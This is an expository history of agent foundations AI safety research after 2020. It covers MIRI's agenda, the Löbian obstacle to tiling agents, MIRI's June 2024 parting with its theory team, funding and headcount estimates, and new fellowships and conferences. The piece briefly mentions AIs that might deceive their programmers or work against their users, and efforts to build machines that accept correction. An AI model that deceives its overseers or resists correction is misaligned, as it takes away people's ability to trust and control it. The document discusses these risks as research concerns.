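# How the agent foundations research community shrank and reorganized after 2020

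## What agent foundations research is, and why MIRI gave it up

Agent foundations is a branch of AI safety research that uses mathematics and philosophy to work out what an agent is (a system that holds beliefs, pursues goals and chooses actions) and when people could trust a very capable one. Researchers look for exact concepts and theorems that would hold for any such system, including machines far more intelligent than people. Empirical alignment research, by contrast, runs experiments on existing AI models. From 2013 the main center for agent foundations was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. MIRI's leaders came to think that the work could not produce useful results in time, and in June 2024 they parted ways with the team doing it.

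The field takes its name from a MIRI research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), which listed open problems for mathematicians and computer scientists. MIRI chose that title only in July 2016, to distinguish the agenda from another it was starting, according to a note in MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). Nobody knew much about how smarter-than-human AI would be built, so MIRI aimed to develop what its agenda page called "the basic conceptual tools and theory" that engineers would need later.

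Soares and Fallenstein used the history of chess to explain their aim, which was to do for general intelligence what Claude Shannon had done for chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mechanism could play the game, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Shannon described chess as a search through a tree of possible moves and replies. No computer can search the whole tree, but anyone who understands the idea knows what a practical chess program should approximate.

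The researchers asked how an agent can model a world that contains the agent itself, how it should weigh actions it will not take, what probability it should give to a mathematical statement it has not had time to prove or refute, and how it can reason about agents more intelligent than itself. They also asked how to design a machine that lets its programmers correct it, and how a machine could learn what people value. They chose these problems because they thought nobody could safely hand them over to an AI. For instance, an AI with a motive to deceive its programmers would be a poor choice for removing that motive.

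"Agent foundations" can mean MIRI's agenda, later restated in *Embedded Agency* (2018) by the MIRI researchers Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, or, more broadly, any theory of what agency is. The *Agent Foundations* tag on LessWrong, the discussion site where much of the field publishes, follows the broad sense. It includes work on AIXI (a mathematical ideal of a learning agent), an explainer of computational mechanics and a post on whether the invisible hand of the market is an agent. We have to choose between the two senses before asking whether the field shrank after 2020, because MIRI's decisions most directly affected work in the narrow sense.

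### An example: tiling agents

Tiling is the question of when an agent that can rewrite itself or build a successor will preserve some property through every later version, the way one tile repeats across a floor. The property might be a rule against harming people. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) posed the question in formal logic and showed that the most straightforward approach fails.

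Suppose agent A takes an action only after proving, from a set of axioms T, that the action serves its goal. A is considering building agent B, which has the same goal, axioms and rule but is more capable. A cannot check each of B's choices in advance, because if A could work out everything B would do, B would not be more intelligent than A. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Vingean principle, after the writer Vernor Vinge. A therefore needs a general argument that B's actions will serve the goal. The natural one is that B acts only after proving from T that an action serves the goal, and that whatever T proves is true.

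The trouble lies in "whatever T proves is true". To use that step, A has to prove from T itself that if T proves a statement φ, then φ holds. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic from 1955, T can do this only for statements that it proves anyway:

if T ⊢ (□φ → φ), then T ⊢ φ

"T ⊢ φ" means that T proves φ, and "□φ" is the claim, written in T's own language, that T proves φ. If T proved that □φ implies φ for every statement φ, it would prove every statement, including false ones, and its proofs would be worthless. A can still approve a successor B with weaker axioms, but B could then approve only a weaker C, so the reasoning power that the agents can trust shrinks with each generation. An agent cannot approve the successor one would want, which is at least as strong as itself. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this the Löbian obstacle.

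The problem matters for safety because people may build a modest system that improves itself until it is superintelligent, rather than building a superintelligent one directly. Safety would then depend on how well the early system judges its own modifications. In his post introducing the paper, Yudkowsky argued for using proof because small risks add up over many steps. If each self-modification carried, say, an independent 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, a system would have about a 37 per cent chance of getting through a hundred of them. Statistical testing leaves a risk of that sort at every step, which a proof avoids if its axioms are true. Yudkowsky conceded that the paper was "very far off from how a realistic AI would work", but argued that someone who cannot solve the simple version must be very far from building a stable self-modifying machine.

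Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle for agents that reason by logic, but they left open the case of agents that reason with probabilities, as any realistic agent must. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) took up that case in *Understanding Trust*, starting from Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. They define one agent as trusting another if the first would not want to modify the second when given the chance. Their agents follow updateless decision theory, under which an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before learning which situation it was in.

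The simplest theorem by Demski and colleagues takes a few lines. It compares a policy, a complete plan of what to do in each situation, with a second policy that behaves the same outwardly but never modifies itself. If the world is "fair", meaning that policies with the same outward behaviour have the same expected utility, the two score equally. An agent that chooses the best policy therefore never strictly prefers one that modifies itself. Demski and colleagues call the result "not very satisfying". The agent fixes its whole policy in one computation, so it never has to trust a later self whose choices it cannot foresee. They also prove a version for agents that choose one action at a time, but only by assuming that the agent's separate choices never work against each other, which comes close to assuming the trust they want to explain. They describe all of this as mathematical sketches,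 and the realistic case was still open twelve years after the first paper.

### MIRI's changes of strategy, 2013–2023

MIRI's January 2024 strategy update, by its chief executive Malo Bourgon, describes several changes of course before the organization took up agent foundations. Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, on the theory that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He decided that the theory was wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to making such AI safe. From about 2006 to 2012 it mostly built communities of people concerned with existential risk. It made agent foundations its focus in 2013.

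Agent foundations research had the full attention of MIRI's researchers for only about three years. In July 2016 MIRI announced another agenda, on aligning machine-learning systems, which would take about half of the team's time from then on, according to MIRI's *New paper* (2016). In 2017 the leadership moved MIRI's main effort again, to an engineering-heavy programme that it kept largely secret. The aim, as far as MIRI described it, was to find a new way to build AI whose thinking people could understand, without relying on gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks.

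In December 2020, Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that this programme had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He was unsure whether to blame the execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) described the outcome more mildly as "less concrete progress than we expected".

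The rest of the same document shows that Soares's phrase was not a verdict on agent foundations, since the two pieces of public work that MIRI singled out as its most interesting of the year were both theories of agency. One was Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, which treats the boundary between an agent and its environment as something to derive rather than assume. The other was infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, a theory of how to reason when the truth may lie outside every hypothesis one can consider. Demski contributed a list of his own results, including an argument in decision theory.

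But Soares gave a reason that could apply to any slow research. He wrote that the field was working to a deadline, and that it was better to abandon a project that was too slow to meet it in favor of one that had a real chance. Three and a half years later, MIRI's leaders applied the same reasoning to agent foundations.

In between, the team continued at the same size. Bourgon describes 2021 and 2022 as years of looking for better plans, talking with other researchers and writing up MIRI's views, with "smaller-scale support" for agent foundations and for what remained of the 2017 programme. According to a footnote, MIRI did not try to expand the agent foundations team. MIRI's leaders were pessimistic, and in late 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that he saw no way out "through hard work alone".

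MIRI turned to policy and communications in 2023. According to Bourgon, its hope in technical work had fallen, while its hope in politics, which had been low, had risen. Some at MIRI were more impressed than they had expected to be by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT, and thought dangerous AI might need few or no further breakthroughs. Yudkowsky's article in *TIME* that March, which called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, was received better than MIRI had foreseen, and the heads of the leading AI companies signed a statement ranking extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. MIRI's first aim became an international agreement to stop progress toward smarter-than-human AI, with research ranked third.

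In the autumn of 2023, most of MIRI's researchers answered a poll on when artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, would arrive. According to a footnote to the update, the median answer was 9 years and the mean was 14.6, pulled up by one answer of 52 years. The staff's timelines had shortened since MIRI published its agenda, when it allowed that smarter-than-human machines might be "many decades away".

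Timelines were only part of the reason. According to another footnote, Soares and Yudkowsky thought humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its present level of intelligence, but should first find ways to make people smarter and leave the problem to them. In a Twitter remark that a reader copied under the LessWrong version of MIRI's (2024) update, Yudkowsky said he no longer believed that the present civilization would solve alignment even with 30 to 50 years of hard work. On that view, the agent foundations programme as MIRI ran it would not have succeeded even with a few more decades.

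Lisa Thiergart, a colleague of Bourgon's, dissented in the update itself. She agreed that MIRI could help with a short-term push for regulation, but thought its real advantage over the medium and long term was research. She doubted that campaigning would win substantial regulation within one to three years, and expected more from persuading AI companies' decision-makers and building a scientific consensus. Rather than defend agent foundations as it stood, she wanted more empirical staff and more work that regulators could use, such as safety standards. The team's experience would feed into theoretical frameworks for that purpose.

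### The parting of June 2024

In January 2024 Bourgon still wrote that MIRI was continuing its alignment research and expanding the research team. Demski later recalled that the decision about the agent foundations group's future took up much of his research time in the first half of that year, so the group's future was in question in January or soon after.

MIRI announced in its June 2024 newsletter that the agent foundations team, "including Scott Garrabrant and others", would leave at the end of the month to continue their work as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up the team and sponsored it within the organization. As AI advanced, both had grown more pessimistic about this type of work yielding significant results "within the relevant timeframes", and they had moved on to other priorities. MIRI still described the team's output as "stellar".

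Senior leaders had considered keeping the team but changing what it worked on, or making it an independent group under MIRI's fiscal sponsorship, in which a charity lends a project its legal status and holds its donations. AI Impacts, another research group, already had such an arrangement. MIRI said that parting ways "made the most sense" but did not explain why it rejected the alternatives.

The refusal to sponsor the team is harder to understand, because the donors' money would have been restricted to the team. A reader of the copy that MIRI (2024) posted on LessWrong asked why an organization that wants a pause in AI development would not sponsor research on the problems the pause is supposed to give people time to solve. A shortage of funds does not seem to be the reason, since MIRI (2024) reported at the end of that year that it had not needed a formal fundraiser since 2019.

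### Where the researchers went

Most of the researchers whose later careers are public kept working on agent foundations after leaving MIRI. Demski is the clearest example. In August 2024, a little over a month after losing his job, he published *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (Demski, 2024). He wrote that MIRI had "eliminated" the team, whereas MIRI had described the change as parting ways. He had no grant yet and had opened a page for small donations, but he planned to continue roughly the same work, as several people inside and outside MIRI had advised. He intended to work mainly on tiling, to learn when AI systems will preserve their own safety properties and when people are justified in trusting an AI.

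Demski did plan to change how he worked, by publishing more and opening some of his research calls to the public. MIRI's research had been secret by default for years, out of concern that it might speed up dangerous AI, and he said the experience had left him somewhat burned out on secrecy. He found it hard to see how hidden work could do any good. People at MIRI had assumed, he wrote, that a good enough result would somehow lead to action, but he never understood how. He also thought the lack of public feedback slowed secret research significantly, though some at MIRI disagreed. He still accepted secrecy for some work, roughly that on dangerous AI capabilities.

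If Demski is right about feedback, MIRI's leaders caused some of the slowness they held against their research. Outsiders would find this hard to check, because the published papers are a poor guide to how fast the researchers were moving. MIRI warned in 2020 that its public work was unrepresentative of its research as a whole.

Demski kept to his plan. *Understanding Trust* appeared in March 2025, and he was still posting on Löb's theorem and related topics that November. Garrabrant, the only member MIRI named in its announcement, left at the end of June 2024 with the stated intention of continuing independently. The announcement does not establish whether Sam Eisenstat, another MIRI theorist, left on the same date or what he planned to do next. The Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE) later formed to support the former MIRI researchers.

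Kosoy, whose work MIRI had praised in 2020, also kept working on the mathematics. She announced a paper on learning theory in June 2025 and a mentorship in January 2026. Evan Hubinger, whose research at MIRI was more about machine-learning systems than agent foundations, had left before the parting. In *Why I'm joining Anthropic*, he wrote that after three years as a research fellow he was joining the AI company as a safety researcher. He said he was not giving up theoretical work and had not substantially changed his beliefs about AI safety.

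Tsvi Benson-Tilsen left agent foundations research. He joined MIRI in June 2017, according to Foresight Institute's *Tsvi Benson-Tilsen*, and worked on logical uncertainty and on decision-making that stays stable when an agent reflects on itself. *Former MIRI Researcher Solving AI Alignment by Engineering Smarter Human Babies* (2025), an episode of the podcast Doom Debates, puts his time there at seven years, so he would have left at about the same time as the team. He then co-founded the Berkeley Genomics Project with Rachel Reid. It promotes the genetic engineering of human embryos, sperm and eggs, partly to produce more people of exceptional intelligence. On his profile at Manifund, a crowdfunding site, Benson-Tilsen describes his work as "former AGI alignment at MIRI, now human intelligence enhancement".

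Benson-Tilsen's reason was that he had concluded neither he nor anyone else alive was smart enough to solve the problem, as Genetic Literacy Project's *Singularity crisis ahead?* reports. In his funding appeal, Berkeley Genomics Project's *accelerating strong human germline genomic engineering to make lots of geniuses*, he calls alignment "likely far too difficult for the current generation of humans" and argues for delaying AGI until smarter people can work on it. His position is close to that of Soares and Yudkowsky, but his plan needs much more time than MIRI's median forecast allowed, since the children would have to be born and grow up first. He assigns substantial probability both to AGI arriving too soon for them to help and to it arriving late enough that they could.

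## How many people and how much money remained

Most of MIRI's theorists continued their work after June 2024 but no longer shared an employer, and nobody publishes a census of the field. The closest substitute is a yearly survey of technical AI safety by Arb Research, a research group. For each line of work, it lists some of the people involved, the funders and an estimate of size in full-time equivalents (FTEs), where two half-time researchers count as one. The first two editions were *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* (2023) and *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, and a third followed in December 2025.

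### Counting the researchers

The surveys are least informative about the largest change, the end of MIRI's agent foundations team. The theory chapter of the 2023 edition has no entry for the team, so it gives no headcount to compare with later ones. In the 2024 edition, "MIRI Agent Foundations" appears only in a "Graveyard" of inactive work, with a note that some of its members "continue to work on alignment elsewhere". The surveys do track several smaller groups doing similar research. The table gives Arb's FTE estimates for these groups, including Arb's own question marks.

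| Line of work | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning-theoretic agenda (Vanessa Kosoy) | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Natural abstractions (John Wentworth) | 2? | 1–10 | 1–10 |
| Dovetail (Alex Altair) | no entry of its own | 2 | part of "Agent foundations", no figure |
| Tiling agents (Abram Demski) | no entry | no entry | 1–10 |
| QACI (Tamsin Leake) | 3? | 1–10 | no entry |

Natural abstractions is the study of whether different minds arrive at the same concepts. Dovetail tries to put ideas such as "agency" into mathematical form. QACI (question-answer counterfactual intervals) is a proposal for giving an AI a goal written entirely in mathematics.

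Kosoy's group is the only one with a single number in every edition, and it grew slightly. Arb switched to ranges for most of the others, so only a very large change would show. Arb first put Altair's group at 1–10, but Altair commented that the right figure was 2, averaged over 2024. The number for tiling is probably also near the bottom of its range, since Demski is the only person listed.

Arb's general entry for agent foundations in 2025 lists eight names and ten papers, but no FTE figure or funder. The names include Demski, his former MIRI colleague Sam Eisenstat, and Altair with several of his collaborators. The papers include blog posts and a report on Dovetail's fellowship. Adding the people listed under tiling, natural abstractions and Kosoy's agenda brings the total to 15, with nobody counted twice. Arb presents these as "some names", so the true number is probably higher, though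 some of the 15 may work on the subject only part of the time. By comparison, Arb estimated that 100–200 FTEs were working on reverse-engineering neural networks, which is one area of empirical research.

All of these figures are rough. Arb's reviewers spent about an hour on each entry in 2024 and about two hours in 2025. They used only public information and described themselves as non-specialists in almost all of the work. After the 2025 edition came out, someone from AE Studio pointed out that Arb had given the wrong titles for all three of AE Studio's listed outputs. In 2024 the reviewers said that they left out exploratory research and anything else without a manifesto. This omission matters particularly for agent foundations, because a theorist who is still looking for the right question may well have no manifesto.

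The count depends heavily on the definition. The 2025 theory chapter also covers proofs that a safety procedure would work given unlimited resources, formal explanations of what neural networks do, and models of when an AI would accept correction. Arb's estimates for the whole chapter, excluding the general agent foundations entry, total 14 to 73 FTEs. Two entries that Arb filed under interpretability are also mathematical alignment research in the broad sense. One covers singular learning theory, which uses geometry to explain how neural networks learn, and the other includes computational mechanics, a theory of the structure a system needs in order to predict something. At 10–50 FTEs each, they raise the total to between 34 and 173, though many of these people run experiments on existing models.

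Agent foundations in the narrow sense lost its largest employer and had perhaps one or two dozen identifiable researchers left in 2025. Calculating a percentage decline would require a reliable earlier count. The wider group was several times larger, and some of it was new. Work on proofs with unlimited resources, for instance, had 5–10 FTEs in 2025 but did not appear in either earlier theory chapter.

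### Open Philanthropy's doubts and its grants

Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, provided about half of MIRI's budget for several years but was never convinced by agent foundations. In 2016 it asked MIRI for its best recent work and received five papers or results. Four concerned the agenda's question of how probable an unproved mathematical statement is, and the fifth concerned how a system can reason about computations like its own. Four technical advisers and eight outside academics shared the reviewing, and Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda and its relevance to safety.

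The reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, except for one paper on proof software. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. Its advisers generally doubted that solving the agenda's problems would be crucial for safety. They also agreed strongly that the research was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years, by 2036. The median forecast in MIRI's 2023 staff poll was about 2032. By 2023, MIRI's leaders held a view close to that of the advisers.

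MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would not be impressed without far more discussion than they had time for, whether or not the research was going well. Open Philanthropy published the prediction and said it had seen no compelling alternative way to judge progress. If MIRI was right, reviewers could not tell good theoretical work from bad in a review of this kind, and a funder would have to rely mainly on its opinion of the researchers.

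Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more full-time researchers, but gave $500,000 instead. It gave that much partly because it did not fully trust its own assessment of the research. Few people were qualified to judge the work, and Paul Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these topics longest, was also the most optimistic about it. Open Philanthropy also wanted a variety of approaches in a small field and expected MIRI to have trouble raising money from traditional sources. It wanted to recognize MIRI's early work explaining the alignment problem and to compensate its staff for time spent on the review. But it warned that it was unlikely to still be renewing its support in two or three years without a stronger case for the research.

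One of the five results, logical induction, is a method of giving probabilities to unproved statements. No outside academic had reviewed it in 2016, because it was unpublished and MIRI had therefore asked for confidentiality. In 2017 a leading machine-learning researcher with an interest in safety wrote a very positive review. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017*, the review was one of two main reasons for a new grant of $3.75 million over three years. The other was that Open Philanthropy had by then made more grants in AI safety, so a large one to MIRI would look less like a special endorsement. Most of its advisers' arguments still left it skeptical, but it now thought MIRI's research had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable".

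Open Philanthropy's next two grants to MIRI were $2,652,500 over two years, awarded in 2019, and $7,703,750, awarded in 2020. Neither depended on a new technical assessment. Both times, Open Philanthropy said it saw the pros and cons much as before, and a committee set the amount by combining its members' judgments. The 2020 grant was the largest MIRI had received. According to MIRI, $1.46 million of it came through a partnership with Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. Together with the second half of the 2019 grant, it covered roughly 60 per cent of MIRI's expected budget for 2020 and 2021.

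Open Philanthropy's four awards add up to about $14.6 million, but they were for general support, so the total doesn't measure funding for agent foundations. Most of the money came in the last three awards, after MIRI had moved its main effort from agent foundations to the secret engineering programme.

It continued to spend heavily on AI safety after that, offering $40 million in 2025 for technical research in 21 areas. But of the four entries in Arb's 2025 survey that best fit the narrow definition, only Kosoy's lists Coefficient Giving as a funder. The other three list no funder, which may mean only that Arb did not find one.

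### The money that stayed at MIRI

MIRI could afford to keep the team. From 2019 to 2023 it spent between $5.4 million (in 2022) and $7.7 million (in 2020) a year, compared with $1.65 million in 2015, when agent foundations was its main programme. It projected that it would spend $5.6 million in 2024 and end the year with $16 million in reserves, enough for just over two years. It planned to spend more in 2025 as it hired for communications and policy.

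Much of the support behind MIRI's reserves came in 2020 and 2021, when it was still mainly a research organization. MIRI acknowledged that it did not know how many of the funders who had backed its alignment research would also back its new strategy. The money raised in those years stayed with MIRI, and the researchers who left had to apply for their own funding.

### Living on small grants

The 2024 edition of Arb's survey found $238,000 in publicly announced funding for three groups across 2023 and 2024: $123,000 for Kosoy's agenda, $60,000 for Dovetail and $55,000 for QACI. That was less than the cost of one additional researcher at MIRI in 2016, which was between $250,000 and $375,000 a year by Open Philanthropy's figures.

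Announced funding is only a minimum, and Arb listed a funder for natural abstractions but found no amount. Still, the gap between this research and better-funded work is too large for incomplete counting to explain. Over the same two years, Arb found $6.4 million for Redwood Research, which designs ways to use AI systems safely even if those systems are working against their users, and $4.9 million for Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Theorists whose mathematics dealt directly with neural networks were also better funded. The Alignment Research Center's work on formal explanations of how networks behave had $1.7 million.

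Dovetail's money came from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which pays many individual AI safety researchers. A commenter on the 2023 edition described one way such support can work. They had cut their hours at MIRI to pursue a theoretical problem about optimization, and the LTFF paid for the work several months after it was done. Paying afterward lets the funder judge a result instead of a proposal, but it suits only researchers who can afford to wait and projects that produce a result within months.

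The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), financed mainly by the technology investor Jaan Tallinn, was another possible source. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* ranks it second among funders of AI safety, with about $30 million given by the time of writing. SFF had been generous to some theorists. In 2023 Arb put QACI's resources at more than $438,000 and listed SFF as the funder. A year later Arb found $55,000, but that figure covered announced funding rather than total resources. By 2025 QACI had disappeared from the survey. AFFINE applied to SFF on behalf of the former MIRI researchers but received little from it.

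Demski asked the public for support through Patreon, a site where supporters pledge a monthly sum. He did not expect it to become his main income, but he wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that he would much prefer support from people who valued his work to having to "justify my work regularly in grant applications". One reader replied that he would need hundreds of backers at the highest level on offer to earn a salary, which was a lot to ask of such a small community. At $50 a month, for example, 200 backers would provide $120,000 a year before fees. Others urged him to add more expensive options, and somebody soon signed up at $500 a month. He would have needed 20 donors at that rate to reach the same income.

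### Slow theory and short grants

Demski's complaint about applications reflects a mismatch between the research and how it is funded. The tiling problem had been open for eleven years when he left MIRI. A researcher on a one-year grant has to show a funder some progress long before such a problem is likely to be solved, and may spend much of the year working out what the question should be. Arb described Dovetail's 2024 output as "mostly exposition but it's early days". That may be a good first year in a field without settled concepts, but it gives a funder little basis for deciding whether to renew the grant.

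Funders can reasonably refuse to pay indefinitely for research whose progress outsiders cannot see. When Open Philanthropy examined such research closely in 2016, it found more reason for doubt than for confidence. A theorist can also win over a skeptical funder with a finished result and one respected reader, as MIRI did with logical induction. But MIRI could pay its researchers from other donations while they finished that work. A researcher who depends on one grant after another has no such funding, and is better off choosing a problem that will produce a paper by the next deadline.

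Kosoy kept her agenda funded by drawing on many funders and fitting her mathematics into their programmes. In 2023 Arb listed four sources for her agenda, including MIRI and the research training programme MATS. By 2025 the list had replaced all four with SFF, Coefficient Giving and two British government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The estimated size of her group was unchanged from 2024. According to a footnote in the 2024 edition, ARIA supported her agenda indirectly, by paying her for work on "Guaranteed Safe AI". That programme aims to build systems that must prove an action safe before anyone carries it out, and Arb identified more than $10 million in funding for it over 2023 and 2024.

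## New conferences, fellowships and seminars, 2021–2026

The theorists who left MIRI in 2024 lost their salaries and their colleagues. Several newer organizations now give theorists places to meet, publish and train beginners. The oldest of them, PIBBSS, had been running for about two years when the MIRI team broke up.

### PIBBSS and the sciences of intelligent behaviour

Nora Ammann and a colleague known as TJ organized PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems), a summer fellowship, with LTFF funding. Applications for the first round closed in January 2022. The organizers sought applicants from evolutionary biology, neuroscience, linguistics, legal theory and other fields that study complex behaviour. Each fellow would spend 10 to 12 weeks on a project connecting their field to AI safety, with an alignment researcher as mentor.

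Nobody could observe a superintelligent machine, so the organizers of PIBBSS hoped to apply what scientists had learned about brains, ecosystems and institutions, which also adapt, learn and pursue goals. A comparison between evolution and AI training, for example, can mislead anyone who doesn't know both subjects well enough to notice where it fails. Few alignment researchers have time to master a second science, and few biologists have any reason to learn about alignment, so PIBBSS paired them. It had the mentors propose the projects to guard against analogies that nobody in alignment could use.

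One early proposal concerned why organisms are robust enough to survive many mutations. Biologists have two explanations. Robust designs may be so common that a random search is likely to find one, or natural selection may favour them. Knowing how much each explanation contributes might help researchers train AI systems that stay robust and keep accepting correction.

According to PIBBSS's *What can we learn from biological and social systems*, the first cohort had 20 fellows, from fields as different as computational neuroscience and the humanities. By early 2024 PIBBSS had supported about 40 fellows and was hosting five "affiliates", researchers on longer contracts. For 2025 it also invited mathematicians, philosophers and engineers. It has since renamed itself Principles of Intelligence (PrincInt) and counts 73 alumni in government, universities and AI safety labs.

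Agent foundations projects were probably a minority at PIBBSS, though it has not published a breakdown by subject. Demski and Wentworth were among the mentors by 2024, and Kosoy offered projects for 2026. But the alumni PrincInt features include a law professor who works on AI governance and a neuroscientist who moved to Anthropic. They also include the philosopher Daniel Herrmann, a 2022 fellow who later led the agent foundations track at a new conference.

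### ILIAD and the Carnegie Mellon meetings

That conference was ILIAD. *Announcing ILIAD* (Ammann and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2024) invited applications on 5 June 2024, the same month that MIRI parted with its agent foundations team. When a reader asked what ILIAD stood for, the replies were all jokes. ILIAD became a yearly event, and a smaller series of meetings at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh dealt only with agent foundations.

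| Meeting | Dates | Place | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILIAD | 28 August–3 September 2024 | Berkeley | about 120 |
| Agent Foundations 2025 | 3–7 March 2025 | Pittsburgh | 30–40 planned |
| ODYSSEY (second ILIAD) | 25–29 August 2025 | Berkeley | more than 100 |
| Agent Foundations 2026 | 2–6 March 2026 | Pittsburgh | about 35 planned |
| AENEID (third ILIAD) | 3–7 August 2026 | Berkeley | 150–200 planned |

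ILIAD's first conference had five tracks. One covered agent foundations, and three others covered singular learning theory, computational mechanics and the use of causal models to study agents' incentives. Wentworth led the fifth, on how these subjects fitted together. Participants could also propose and run their own sessions. The speakers included Garrabrant, who had left MIRI two months earlier, Kosoy, and James Crutchfield, who pioneered computational mechanics. For ODYSSEY, ILIAD added debate, in which two AI systems argue against each other so that a person can judge a question too hard to check directly.

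The ILIAD organizers also wanted somewhere to publish. They believed that academic journals were poorly suited to abstract work on alignment, and that most of it therefore appeared on LessWrong and its sister site, the Alignment Forum. Some academics thought that work was sloppy and ignorant of earlier literature, while some alignment researchers thought academia was slow, obsessed with credentials and unwilling to face the hard problems. The organizers saw "substantial truth" in many of these complaints and started a proceedings journal to bring the two groups together.

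The first issue contained nine workshop papers and took more than eight months, a delay the organizers called "silly". They had asked each author to review two other submissions chosen at random, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise. For the second issue, they aimed to finish reviews within two months and planned to pay about $200 for a useful review and $400 for an outstanding one. One reviewer of each accepted paper would earn another $100 for writing a second abstract, the one they would have liked to read before starting. The organizers planned to reject most interpretability work, since other journals would already take it, but were glad to consider a paper comparing definitions of "agent".

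ODYSSEY again drew more than 100 people, according to the conference's own page, which is copied in Longterm Wiki's *ILIAD Conference on AI Safety and Governance*. ILIAD's *Announcing* gives a planned attendance of 150 to 200 for 2026.

The Carnegie Mellon meetings better represent agent foundations in the narrow sense. The topics in *Agent Foundations 2025 at CMU* included updateless decision theory, embedded agency, logical induction, infra-Bayesianism and natural abstractions, most of which came from MIRI or people who had worked with it. One reader remembered an earlier conference in 2023. Iliad, the organization behind ILIAD, ran the 2026 meeting, and *Announcing* (Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2025) called it the third in the series.

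The Pittsburgh meeting was planned for about the same number of people in 2026 as in 2025, while ILIAD had room for many more. Planned attendance is a poor measure of a field, and ILIAD offered travel support to those who needed it, but the 2025 Pittsburgh meeting offered none. Still, the figures suggest that most of the growth was in other kinds of theory.

### How a residency became the Iliad Intensive and Fellowship

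Iliad and PIBBSS jointly ran a research residency in London from 5 January to 13 February 2026. It was for people with a doctorate in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science, or equivalent experience, and paid $6,000 to $15,000 for the six weeks. Residents were to leave with a detailed research proposal, which Iliad would help them submit to outside funders to seek another 6 to 24 months of support.

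PIBBSS listed 35 possible topics in its announcement and marked 20 of them as better developed, which could mean that a resident would join an existing team. The marked topics included computational mechanics, training dynamics, debate and "universal agents", which includes AIXI, but not "Embedded Agency and Decision Theory" or "Tiling, Delegation, Reflection". A mathematician who wanted to work on MIRI's old problems would therefore have had to start a research direction with a mentor, while one interested in neural networks could join existing research.

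After this pilot, Iliad separated teaching from research. Iliad's *Announcing* describes the Iliad Intensive as a month-long course and the Iliad Fellowship as three months of mentored research. Doing well on the course could lead to a place on the fellowship, which Iliad ran with PrincInt in the summer of 2026. Both programs began in London.

The Intensive takes up about six and a half hours a day, five days a week, and comes with $5,000 toward travel and housing. In April 2026 Iliad had a cohort of 16 from 40 applicants and was considering cohorts of up to 30. The autumn fellowship offered $6,000 a month. Iliad's *Announcing* states that applicants to all the autumn programmes "will be selected on the basis of estimated mathematical strength". The bar for the first course was not extreme. An organizer told one applicant, who had taken calculus and probability courses and self-studied some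 linear algebra and analysis, that this would probably have been enough in April.

Agent foundations, whose problems occupied MIRI for years, takes up one of the course's 20 days. That day covers Löb's theorem, tiling agents, logical induction, updateless decision theory and the thermodynamics of optimization, according to the materials Iliad published. Another day covers AIXI and the conditions under which an agent's preferences amount to maximizing a utility function. The rest of the course covers how neural networks learn, what they represent, how to learn a reward from human behaviour, and the limits of safety guarantees.

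Working this quickly has drawbacks. The course materials introduce the "coherence" argument with an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. An adversary could lead the agent around this cycle, charging a little for each trade, until it had wasted its resources. According to the materials, an agent that reliably avoids such losses must behave as if it had a utility function. One reader, who had published a critique of this argument, was surprised that the materials didn't mention the critique and thought the critics had mostly won the dispute. Iliad reported that participants generally liked the April course and recommended it, but that the teaching was uneven and not everyone was convinced by the choice of topics.

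Iliad then sped up, scheduling Intensives for August, September, October and November 2026, two in Berkeley and two in London. It later added three more fellowship cohorts, of 11 to 14 weeks, to start before the end of the year. Iliad explained that "timelines are short," so the sooner people entered the field, the better. MIRI's leaders had started from the same belief and concluded that agent foundations would take too long. Iliad's plan makes sense only if newcomers can contribute within a few years, perhaps with a lot of help from machines. In 2026 Iliad was also hiring engineers to automate research.

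### AFFINE's month without output

AFFINE tried to protect beginners from deadlines. Its first seminar ran from 28 April to 28 May 2026 at Hostačov, in the countryside near Prague, with thirty participants. Food and lodging were free. AFFINE's *Superintelligence Alignment Seminar (1 month focused upskilling)* lists Demski and Steve Byrnes, who uses neuroscience to study alignment, among the mentors. AFFINE did not require advanced mathematics, and it valued truth-seeking and quick learning far more than knowledge of any particular subject.

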